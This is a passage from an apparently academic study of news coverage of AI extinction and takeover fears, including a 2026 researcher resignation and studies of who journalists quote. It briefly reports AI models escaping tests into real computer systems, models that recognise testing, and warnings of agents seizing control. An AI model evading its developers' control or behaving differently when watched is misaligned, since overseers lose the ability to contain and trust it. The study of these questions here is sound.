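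The coverage may still have made the bill possible, since Wiener introduced it nine months after the extinction statement, when legislators had heard a great deal about the danger. But the statement's organisers also backed the bill and could speak to legislators directly, so alarmed experts had more than one way to reach politicians, as in Britain. Agreeing with them was harder for Newsom than for Sunak, who could host a summit and test models with the companies' cooperation. Newsom would have had to impose legal duties on some of the largest employers in his state.

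### New names and narrower laws

The politics of AI safety changed in 2025. At the next major summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to improve public services. Meyer (2025) reported both in one headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

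Rachovitsa (2025) argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that both bodies narrowed their work to security and dropped the language of fairness, accountability and social harm. If so, present harms received less attention, as critics of the talk about extinction had feared, but under politicians who also disliked that talk. Work on takeover lost less support than the new name suggested. In July 2025 the British institute launched a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. CEPA, an American think tank, reported in 2026 that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos to judge its safety, when the company thought the model too dangerous to release.

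California then passed a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 after Li and other experts had delivered the report he had asked for. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns, but it omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care and its shutdown switch. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Starting in January 2027, it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. In 2026, members of Congress proposed federal rules stronger than SB 53's.

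## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the coverage of autumn 2026

While governments were dropping the word "safety" in 2025, people who feared takeover kept publishing warnings, including a scenario in April, a book in September and a call for a ban in October. A much larger wave of coverage began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons online.

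### A scenario, a book and a call for a ban

*AI 2027* is a fictional history of the near future by the AI Futures Project, a small group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, a company uses AI to automate its own research in 2027, and the resulting systems acquire goals that nobody intended. In one ending the company slows down and people keep control, and in the other the machines kill everyone around 2030. *AI 2027* explained step by step how a catastrophe might happen, which most news stories about the 2023 extinction statement had not done.

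Kevin Roose covered the scenario in *The New York Times* and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who did not think it was grounded in scientific evidence. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. When a columnist asked him whether the government could stop a dangerous AI, he said he did not know, because China might not pause if America did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a June column headlined "What if they're right?", discussed that exchange and concluded that people were "left trusting the companies".

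In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued that anyone who built superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. Editors had often cut the qualifications from Stephen Hawking's warnings, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves wrote a title with an "if" but no "could". The book became a bestseller. *New Scientist* reviewed it under the headline "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says".

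The Future of Life Institute's October statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. *The Guardian* put Harry and Meghan ahead of the "AI pioneers" in its headline, much as editors had once put Hawking ahead of Stuart Russell.

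Earlier that month *The New York Times* had published a guest essay by Witt (2025), *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, whose argument was milder than its headline. Witt recalled that physicists had agreed within months of the discovery of nuclear fission that it could produce a bomb, whereas AI researchers had debated the dangers of AI for a decade without reaching a consensus. The spread of answers in Katja Grace's surveys is consistent with that lack of consensus.

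### The resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems. On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that they were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

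In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) found Coxon's argument more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

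Two Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account of what his colleagues believed. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

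Coxon had no special authority on whether those beliefs were true, because he trained models and did not study how to control them. He told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Hubinger and Bengio would both count as alarmed in a content analysis, but they disagreed about whether a worried researcher should work for the companies.

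### What readers could conclude

The Associated Press reported the resignation plainly, in a story MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It described the summer's incidents in one paragraph and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It attributed the fear of death by 2030 to "some working on AI development", which was more cautious and more accurate than Coxon's own wording, since Yann LeCun and many others who build AI do not share that fear. But it quoted no outside expert, so readers could not tell whether the fear was reasonable. It also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, although X counts views and one person can account for several.

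Other outlets changed the claims in small ways. The headline of Chivers's (2026) report for Semafor, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, attributed one man's phrase to researchers in general. Hubinger had endorsed the warning about extinction, but his remark that Anthropic was trying its best fits badly with an accusation of gambling. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) contradicted its own summary that the industry understood the risks and was going ahead anyway.

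The largest change was in the headline of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which went on to ask whether to invest in a pension. The column combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date, but Hubinger had meant the next ten years. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over that time, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. The column was partly a joke, but readers who remembered the figure would have come away with an estimate that neither man had given.

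*The Irish Times* published three other pieces that week, and their headlines and summaries presented the danger differently. *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) described the real dangers as "not yet clear" and mentioned the Terminator in a caption. Two days later, O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas fed a cycle of hype and the industry's demand for capital. Then Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers", a criticism that could also apply to the newspaper's own coverage.

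Within three weeks, the focus of three Fox News headlines moved from the danger of AI to a dispute over regulation, and then to a race with China. On 9 September, Shea (2026) wrote in *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction* that Coxon feared the technology "could take over the human race", one of the plainest references to takeover in the coverage. Six days later, a Fox live page by Mack and Compton (2026), *Bipartisan, big tech push for AI regulation comes as Trump claims 'hoax'*, led with the president's dismissal of such fears. Sorace's *Trump pushes US to win AI race in meeting with Anthropic CEO* (2026) followed on 28 September.

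According to the technology writer Karl Bode, a *New York Times* programme told listeners that Coxon was taking part in a "rebellion" that would "change everything". Those words present him as a hero, though they reveal little about the rest of the programme. *On the Media*, a public radio programme about journalism, was more detached. Its 19 September episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, promised to unpack a "feverish debate", so its subject was the argument as much as the machines.

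Journalists described Coxon and Hubinger in conflicting ways. Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in the headline of Mills's interview, although he had not exposed any hidden wrongdoing, and a day later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called him "low-level". The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* used "doomsayer", a word that *The New York Times* had applied to Hinton in 2023. Stanciuc called Hubinger a "serving executive", while the science writer Philip Ball thought Hubinger and Coxon might be "mere foot soldiers". Hubinger leads a research team, so neither label fits him well.

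### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, pointed out that more senior people had issued similar warnings. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which reached about 1 million. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development.

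Lichtenberg's main explanation was public anger about data centres, which house the computers AI needs. Polls had shown opinion turning against them in February and March, and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey 77 per cent of respondents worried about higher electricity prices. Hinton had no such anger to draw on when he left Google in 2023 and gave his warning. This explanation is plausible, but people can object to higher electricity prices without believing that AI could cause extinction. The summer's break-ins and Hubinger's public agreement are at least as likely to have mattered, because the break-ins gave reporters a recent event and Hubinger was a second source who still worked for the company.

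He also described an availability cascade, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views therefore showed how widely Coxon's claim had spread, but it was no reason to trust the claim more than Leike's or Sharma's.

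### The critics and the coverage they criticised

The harshest critic was Bode (2026), who wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press had falsely told the public that software had "gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody. Several prominent reports do not fit that description. The Associated Press did not mention awareness. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) had an alarming headline, but it said that today's systems were not plotting to end the world and cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s assessment that they were incapable of causing a loss of control. Coxon had written about systems that "will soon be superhuman". The closest he came to claiming awareness was telling Mills that models "know when they're being tested", which describes their behavior in tests and doesn't require consciousness.

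Bode also mocked Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, but did not mention his longer time at OpenAI. His objection that Coxon had provided "zero evidence" was stronger, though overstated: the break-ins were real, but Coxon published no new findings. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's incident, in which a model entered another company's computers. The model had done something its makers did not want, but Coxon did not explain most of the steps that would lead from there to human extinction.

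In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complained that journalists were badly equipped to question them. He wrote that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a longer essay for *Prospect*, he described Hinton's appearance on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, where Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

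That exchange supports Ball's case, but some reporters did better. The Axios explainer gave a range of estimates, from LeCun's view that doom was much less likely than nuclear war to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. It also quoted Hinton telling CNN that anyone who gave such a probability was "really just making a wild guess", a caveat that would also have helped *Newsnight* viewers.

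In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, written for *Scientific American*, Hall took the claims to outsiders, which the Associated Press had not done. He sought comment from Coxon and Hubinger, without success, and interviewed computer security professionals. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security might be an easier place to start than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was more worried, because existing defences were built for human attackers and thousands of cooperating AI agents might eventually find a way through. Neither settled the question of extinction, but their comments helped readers see which part of the evidence concerned present machines.

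Ball's best point was about whom reporters blamed. They often wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", and National Public Radio used the phrase in the headline of its interview with Coxon, *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). Ball cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argued that OpenAI's engineers had switched off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet by mistake. In Entman's terms, calling the model "rogue" makes it the cause of the problem, whereas Mitchell attributed the problem to the company. A safety researcher could accept much of her account and still worry, because companies will also make mistakes with more capable models.

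### Insiders as judges

Ball thought working in the industry made people less reliable commentators. The linguist Emily Bender, whom he quoted, lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". They had some reason to complain, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and they then work with colleagues who agree. Politicians also cited insiders' authority instead of making an argument. Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts.

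However, Ball's evidence that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong does not favour reassurance, because some of those predictions underestimated progress. The Asilomar panel in 2009 did not foresee deep learning's success, and the researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take far longer to solve hard mathematics problems than it did. Insiders also know things that outsiders do not, including how often models misbehave and whether managers listen to warnings. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture draws on this kind of knowledge, and his job had put him in a position to judge.

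### Does doom sell?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, made the commercial argument most carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He granted that the risks might be real but said the warnings were part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not". He joked that a product that could wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. Investors had put enormous sums into an expensive technology with an uncertain business model, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares.

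Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. He did still hold shares in OpenAI. In posts that The Washington Times (2026) quoted, he added that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he was right, they were toning the alarm down in public, which makes it less likely that they were using it as marketing.

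As in 2023, the charge that warnings are marketing fits scientists outside the companies even less well. Bengio was now urging people to stop working for the leading companies, which would make their products harder to build. He runs a nonprofit laboratory that develops what it considers safer AI, so he has an interest in where researchers work, but that is different from an interest in selling chatbots.

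Serazio could argue that motives do not matter because a sincere warning may attract investors just as well as a cynical one, but he did not show that any had. In his own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI, he found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so companies apparently prefer to advertise AI as helpful rather than dangerous. He also called AI deeply unpopular, and frightened voters may demand restrictions that would cost the companies far more than looking powerful would earn them.

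The executives' conduct gives better grounds for suspicion than Coxon's. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI answered that it was developing safeguards that governments had not yet required. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. A company can believe in the danger, fear its rivals and enjoy a reputation for caution at once, and readers can't tell from its statements alone which of these matters most.

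### What followed

Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Trump disagreed, as International Business Times reported on 11 September in *Trump Says He Has No AI Extinction Concerns* (2026). The next day, Reuters' *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (Shah, 2026) linked Amodei's appeal to the alarm after the resignation. Amodei had warned that large numbers of AI agents might escape control and seize the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

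PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Two days later he called the fears a hoax and compared them to warnings about the climate. He attributed the alarm to the motives of the people spreading it, as reporters had in their 2023 stories about doomers and donors. Much of the coverage then turned to the conflict between politicians. Hallas (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump was "setting himself up for war" with industry leaders and Congress. He nevertheless had dinner with Amodei on 27 September. After talks with President Xi Jinping of China in November, he said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", again without giving details.

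By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the publication Transformer called "the strongest AI bills yet". All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
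| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Bode was right that Congress had passed nothing, but the proposals went well beyond what it had considered after the warnings of 2023.

Two leaders called for international agreements on AI in late November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and his office promised to pursue the idea during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In September Ball had described Burnham's position on AI as "nebulous".

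The Axios column credited Coxon with having "stirred countless members of Congress" to call for regulation. This is probably right about the remarks politicians made in the first two days, because they were answering questions about his posts. It is much less certain that he prompted the bills, because their sponsors had also seen the break-ins, the July letter from AI employees and voters' anger about data centres, any of which might have prompted them to act. Sanders had called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, and Guterres had backed the idea of an international AI agency in 2023.

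Newspapers and broadcasters may deserve only part of the credit for the effects the warning did have. A senator could read Coxon's posts directly on X. Television probably mattered more for Sanders's argument, which he made on the programme where Hinton had endorsed Hubinger's estimate. The news also gave Trump a reason to respond within three days, but it did not persuade him that the danger was real.

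## Whom journalists quote about AI

The two people whose warnings led the news in autumn 2026 had both worked at Anthropic, and one still did. By then, reporters had relied on company sources for years, mostly in stories unrelated to danger. Since 2018, researchers in several countries have counted whom journalists quote about AI. People from business are the largest group in most of these counts, though sometimes by a small margin, and the scholars who appear most often tend to have company ties too.

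### How much comes from companies

In December 2018, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* reported on eight months of coverage in six British outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, 2019) lists them as the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* with its website, *The Guardian*, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of *Wired*. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, six times as many as government, and universities supplied 17 per cent. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

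The first figure has changed in retelling. The Reuters Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, turned it into a third of articles "based on industry sources". Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* later gave it as a third of the unique sources. The two claims differ because one article can quote several kinds of source. An article about a hospital's new scanner, for example, might quote one executive and two doctors.

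The highest share of industry sources comes from the United States. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people it quoted worked in commercial technology. The rest included academics, officials and campaigners. Barakat did not report the number of articles sampled. The count also doesn't separate executives quoted to assess the technology from those who were the subjects of the stories.

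These counts leave out journalists, but *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) includes them as speakers. Eleven coders read 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 per cent and scientists 11.5 per cent. Excluding journalists, business people supplied about 36 per cent and scientists about 31 per cent.

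The team also used software to count speakers in the same material. It ranked politicians first, at 33 per cent, whereas the human coders had given them 3 per cent. The program counted named people who were the subjects of sentences, so it could count a minister who opened a laboratory the same as one who gave an opinion about it.

That difference may explain why two later studies disagree. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) used software to analyse 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, and found that coverage centred more on experts and political leaders in the six months after ChatGPT's release than in the six months before. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) covered ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024, and checked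 by hand that each person counted was a speaker and not just a name. Only 12 per cent of the speakers came from politics.

The German count has the narrowest gap between business and science. Of its 1,247 speakers, 375 came from companies and 372 from science. But 54 of the scientists worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome, such as Google DeepMind. When Lüders and her co-authors counted all 54 as business speakers, business had 34 per cent of the total and science had 26 per cent, though they warned that some of the 54 might not have worked for companies.

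| Study | Coverage | What the percentages count | Business | Science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020 to 2022 | Interpretations of AI, leaving out journalists' own | 36% | 31% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German papers, 2022 to 2024 | Quoted speakers | 30% to 34% | 26% to 30% |
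| Barakat | *The New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |

The rows count different things in different countries, so they do not show a trend, but they do set AI apart from some other sciences. Lüders and colleagues point out that scientists are usually the largest group of speakers in coverage of cloning, stem cells and infectious disease. They suggest that business becomes more central to coverage once people expect a technology to make or lose money.

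A Dutch project may eventually show when that happened with AI. *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) covers five newspapers over 75 years. Its preliminary results indicate that the type, nationality and gender of the experts have changed, but it is too early to draw conclusions from them.

### A small group of scholars

A professor quoted about AI may also have ties to industry. For the 2019 Reuters Institute study *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen and three colleagues listed the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They used Google Scholar, where researchers name their own specialities, and included only people with an academic email address. They then searched for each name in 34 British and 80 American news outlets, going back to 1980.

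The ten scholars whom journalists mentioned most received 76.9 per cent of all mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned. A statistical model showed no relationship between academic citations and news mentions. Ryazanov and colleagues later wrongly summarised the result as the ten "most cited" scholars taking up 70 per cent of the media space. The ten most cited scholars received only 7.5 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 3.6 per cent in the United States.

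Company ties were a much better guide to which scholars were mentioned. Forty-nine of the 300 scholars (16 per cent) were affiliated with industry, and they received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the citations. On average, each had about nine times as many mentions as the other scholars. In the model, which also adjusted for citations, field, length of career and gender, the ratio was about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain.

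The result is uncertain because it depends on very few people. Only 12 scholars had more than 30 mentions each, and together they accounted for 64.1 per cent of the total. Nine had strong industry ties. Two were philosophers rather than computer scientists, which suggests that reporters sometimes wanted an academic's views on what AI might lead to, not on engineering. Women made up 6 per cent of all the scholars and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions, but only 1.4 per cent in Britain.

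The study also does not show that a company job makes a scholar famous, because the fame may have come first. Companies were hiring the best-known academics, often while letting them keep a university post. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

The German study seems to contradict the idea that journalists quote the same few people. Of the 860 individuals whom the newspapers quoted, 83 per cent appeared only once, although the other 17 per cent accounted for 43 per cent of all appearances. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman 32, together making up about 5 per cent of the total. The German researchers also counted everyone who spoke about the new chatbots, including teachers and artists who had tried them, whereas Brennen's team followed a fixed list of scholars over four decades. Journalists may well quote a wide range of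 people about using ChatGPT and still call the same few professors about the science.

A single reporter can also write a large share of the coverage. Ryazanov and his co-authors cite a study of 3,098 articles published by four British and American outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz had written more than 200 of them, or about one in 15. He later broke the news of Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. When one reporter writes so much of the coverage, that reporter's choice of sources has an unusual influence on who counts as an expert.

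### Deadlines, press offices and good talkers

Brennen's team interviewed British technology journalists to find out why the same names kept appearing in coverage. One reason was that finding a new source takes hours and the person may say nothing usable, while a familiar source answers quickly and in whole sentences. One journalist said that broadcasters in particular will find someone with "a plausible manner" who speaks well and then stick with that person for too long. Journalists at tabloids and online outlets also had readership targets, which made a reliable subject more attractive than an unfamiliar one.

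Companies make it easier for journalists to quote them. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the journalists interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. Universities also have press offices, though many cannot match a large technology company's publicity budget. Brennen noted in the 2018 press release that newspapers had cut back on specialist science and technology reporters. Generalists are less able to tell which researcher to call or whether an executive's claim is plausible.

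Reporters also take quotations from each other. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material someone else had gathered as "basically bridging the line with stealing". The Press Trust of India did much the same in 2009, when it retold a London newspaper's story about killer robots. A researcher who gives one good interview can therefore appear in many later articles whose writers never judged whether that researcher was the right person to ask. Counts of mentions also include some interviews several times.

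The desk that handles a story also affects whom it quotes. For *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues interviewed 14 journalists and analysed Canadian newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021. Nearly 45 per cent of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages, where reporters look for investments and products and tend to call the people offering them. Nielsen quotes the Canadian team's conclusion that "very few critical voices are heard in legacy media". Stephen Hawking was the critic the newspapers cited most, with 71 mentions.

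Scholars partly select themselves, since not all of them want to talk to the press. Those who do may have a message they want to convey. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Brennen's team that her goal was to "myth-bust". David Hogg, a professor at Leeds, wanted people to understand what AI could and could not do. If academics come forward mainly to correct exaggeration, they will tend to sound reassuring when a reporter asks about takeover, whatever their colleagues think.

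Journalists can have these habits without favouring companies. A reporter who distrusts the whole industry but has a deadline that day will still be tempted to call the company contact who always answers.

### Does the source change the story?

Vicsek and colleagues examined how the tone of their 208 American articles varied with the sources cited. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71 per cent focused mainly on benefits. The share was 46 per cent for articles that also cited someone without a stake, and 12 per cent for those that cited no one with a stake.

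Consulting a second source may make coverage more critical, but the subject of an article probably influences both its tone and its sources. A reporter covering a product launch calls the developer, while a reporter investigating a biased hiring program looks for people it has harmed. The 12 per cent figure is also based on 41 articles, some of which cited nobody.

About a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties still emphasised costs, because the journalists added objections of their own. This happened in 38 per cent of such articles in *The New York Times* and 7 per cent of those in *The Wall Street Journal*. The result fits the finding by Zai and colleagues that most interpretations of AI come from the journalist. A table of sources can therefore leave out much of what makes an article sceptical.

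Of the 32 articles that cited a former company employee, 56 per cent were mainly about costs, compared with 30 per cent of the 155 that cited someone with a current company post. Hinton in 2023 and Jacob Coxon in 2026 both spoke as former employees. The articles that cited activists were the most critical, but there were only eight.

The labels journalists give their sources can also matter. Barakat found *The New York Times* describing people from technology companies simply as "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". In another article, academics and campaigners who warned about the effects of AI went unnamed. Barakat argues that such wording presents companies as the natural place to find expertise. However, the evidence is a handful of examples, and calling an expert "outside" can also add credibility. A reader deciding whether to believe a company's account of its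 own safety tests would want to know that the professor did not work there.

### When alarm and reassurance both come from companies

All these studies count sources on AI in general. Takeover was a minor subject in most of the coverage, so its sources could have been quite different without much effect on the totals. If one article in 20 was about takeover and all of those articles quoted only philosophers, the totals for the whole sample would barely change. The list of 300 scholars also left out Musk and almost certainly Hawking, although reporters had often quoted both on takeover.

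Readers also cannot infer a source's view of AI risk from the source's employer. Musk featured in 12 per cent of the British articles in the 2018 study, and a coder would classify him as an industry source whether he was promoting cars or likening AI to a demon. In 2023, Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement, while Yann LeCun of Meta played down the risk.

The study by Zai and her co-authors comes closest to a count of speakers on takeover. It had a category for extreme hopes and fears, which included the fear that AI would overrule people and cause their extinction. Speakers from business and politics were the most euphoric, and the gloomier ones were mostly campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science. The sample ended 13 days before ChatGPT's release, so it missed the company chiefs who warned of extinction six months after the release and would not have fitted that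 pattern.

If readers hear both alarm and reassurance mainly from companies, they can miss other expert views even in articles that look balanced. A reporter in 2023 could have quoted Altman on the risk of extinction and LeCun against it. Both worked for companies building advanced AI, and neither was likely to argue that companies should stop building it or that the technology was much less impressive than it looked. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Emily Bender, defended those positions, but an article that quoted only the two companies would have left them out.

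Readers may be right to suspect both executives of commercial motives, but they still learn nothing about the danger by doing so.

Companies have evidence that nobody else has, as their disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed, so leaving them out would not solve the problem. Readers also need to hear from people who understand how the systems work and do not depend on their makers, but the German figures suggest that newspapers seldom quote such people. Among the speakers whom Lüders and colleagues could classify as experts on the new chatbots, 41 per cent knew how to build AI systems and 25 per cent assessed their effects on society. Only 20 per cent studied how the systems function and where they fail. The coding of these types was reliable enough only for tentative conclusions.

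When journalists rely on a few people, coverage can also shift when those people change their minds. Canadian newspapers had made Hinton and Yoshua Bengio the faces of a national success, with Hinton appearing more often in English and Bengio in French. When both men became alarmed, they already had reporters' attention. Patriquin (2025) found several prominent people in Canada's AI sector who complained that the two drowned out other researchers and damaged the country's reputation by talking almost solely about existential danger. These critics have an interest in selling AI, and their complaint does not bear on whether Hinton and Bengio are right. But newspapers would have had more researchers to call when the two changed their minds if they had quoted a wider group during the years of enthusiasm.

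## How much coverage concerned takeover, and in what tone

Takeover accounts for only a few per cent of AI coverage in most counts, even though Hawking's interview, Hinton's resignation and Coxon's posts all led the news. Since 2017, researchers have counted the topics and measured the tone of many thousands of articles about AI. Their results vary a good deal, partly because they chose different outlets and defined danger in different ways.

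### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz covered the longest period. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid readers rated each paragraph's outlook on AI and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list appeared in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

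One concern on the list was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that raised this concern was more than three times as high as in the 1980s. But it was mentioned only 231 times in thirty years, or about once every seven weeks, and some of those mentions probably came from the same article. The list had a separate entry for a singularity in which machines replace or kill people, so the 231 mentions may not include every warning of takeover.

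The three readers often disagreed about whether a paragraph raised a concern, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of them had to mark the concern for it to count. To see how much this choice mattered, they examined every paragraph that at least one reader had linked to military uses of AI and judged for themselves which ones expressed that concern.

| Readers who had to tick the box | Precision | Recall |
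|---|---|---|
| At least one | 81% | 100% |
| At least two | 100% | 59% |
| All three | 100% | 18% |

They chose to require only one vote, partly because a stricter rule would have left very few examples of the rarer concerns. Recall is perfect in the top row because they did not check the paragraphs that nobody had ticked.

Fast and Horvitz did not repeat the test for loss of control. If the error rates were the same, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine, and a two-vote rule would have found only about 110, so the choice of rule could have roughly halved the total for the same newspaper. The error rates may have been higher, because loss of control is harder to recognise than a robot soldier. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether a joke about Skynet counts.

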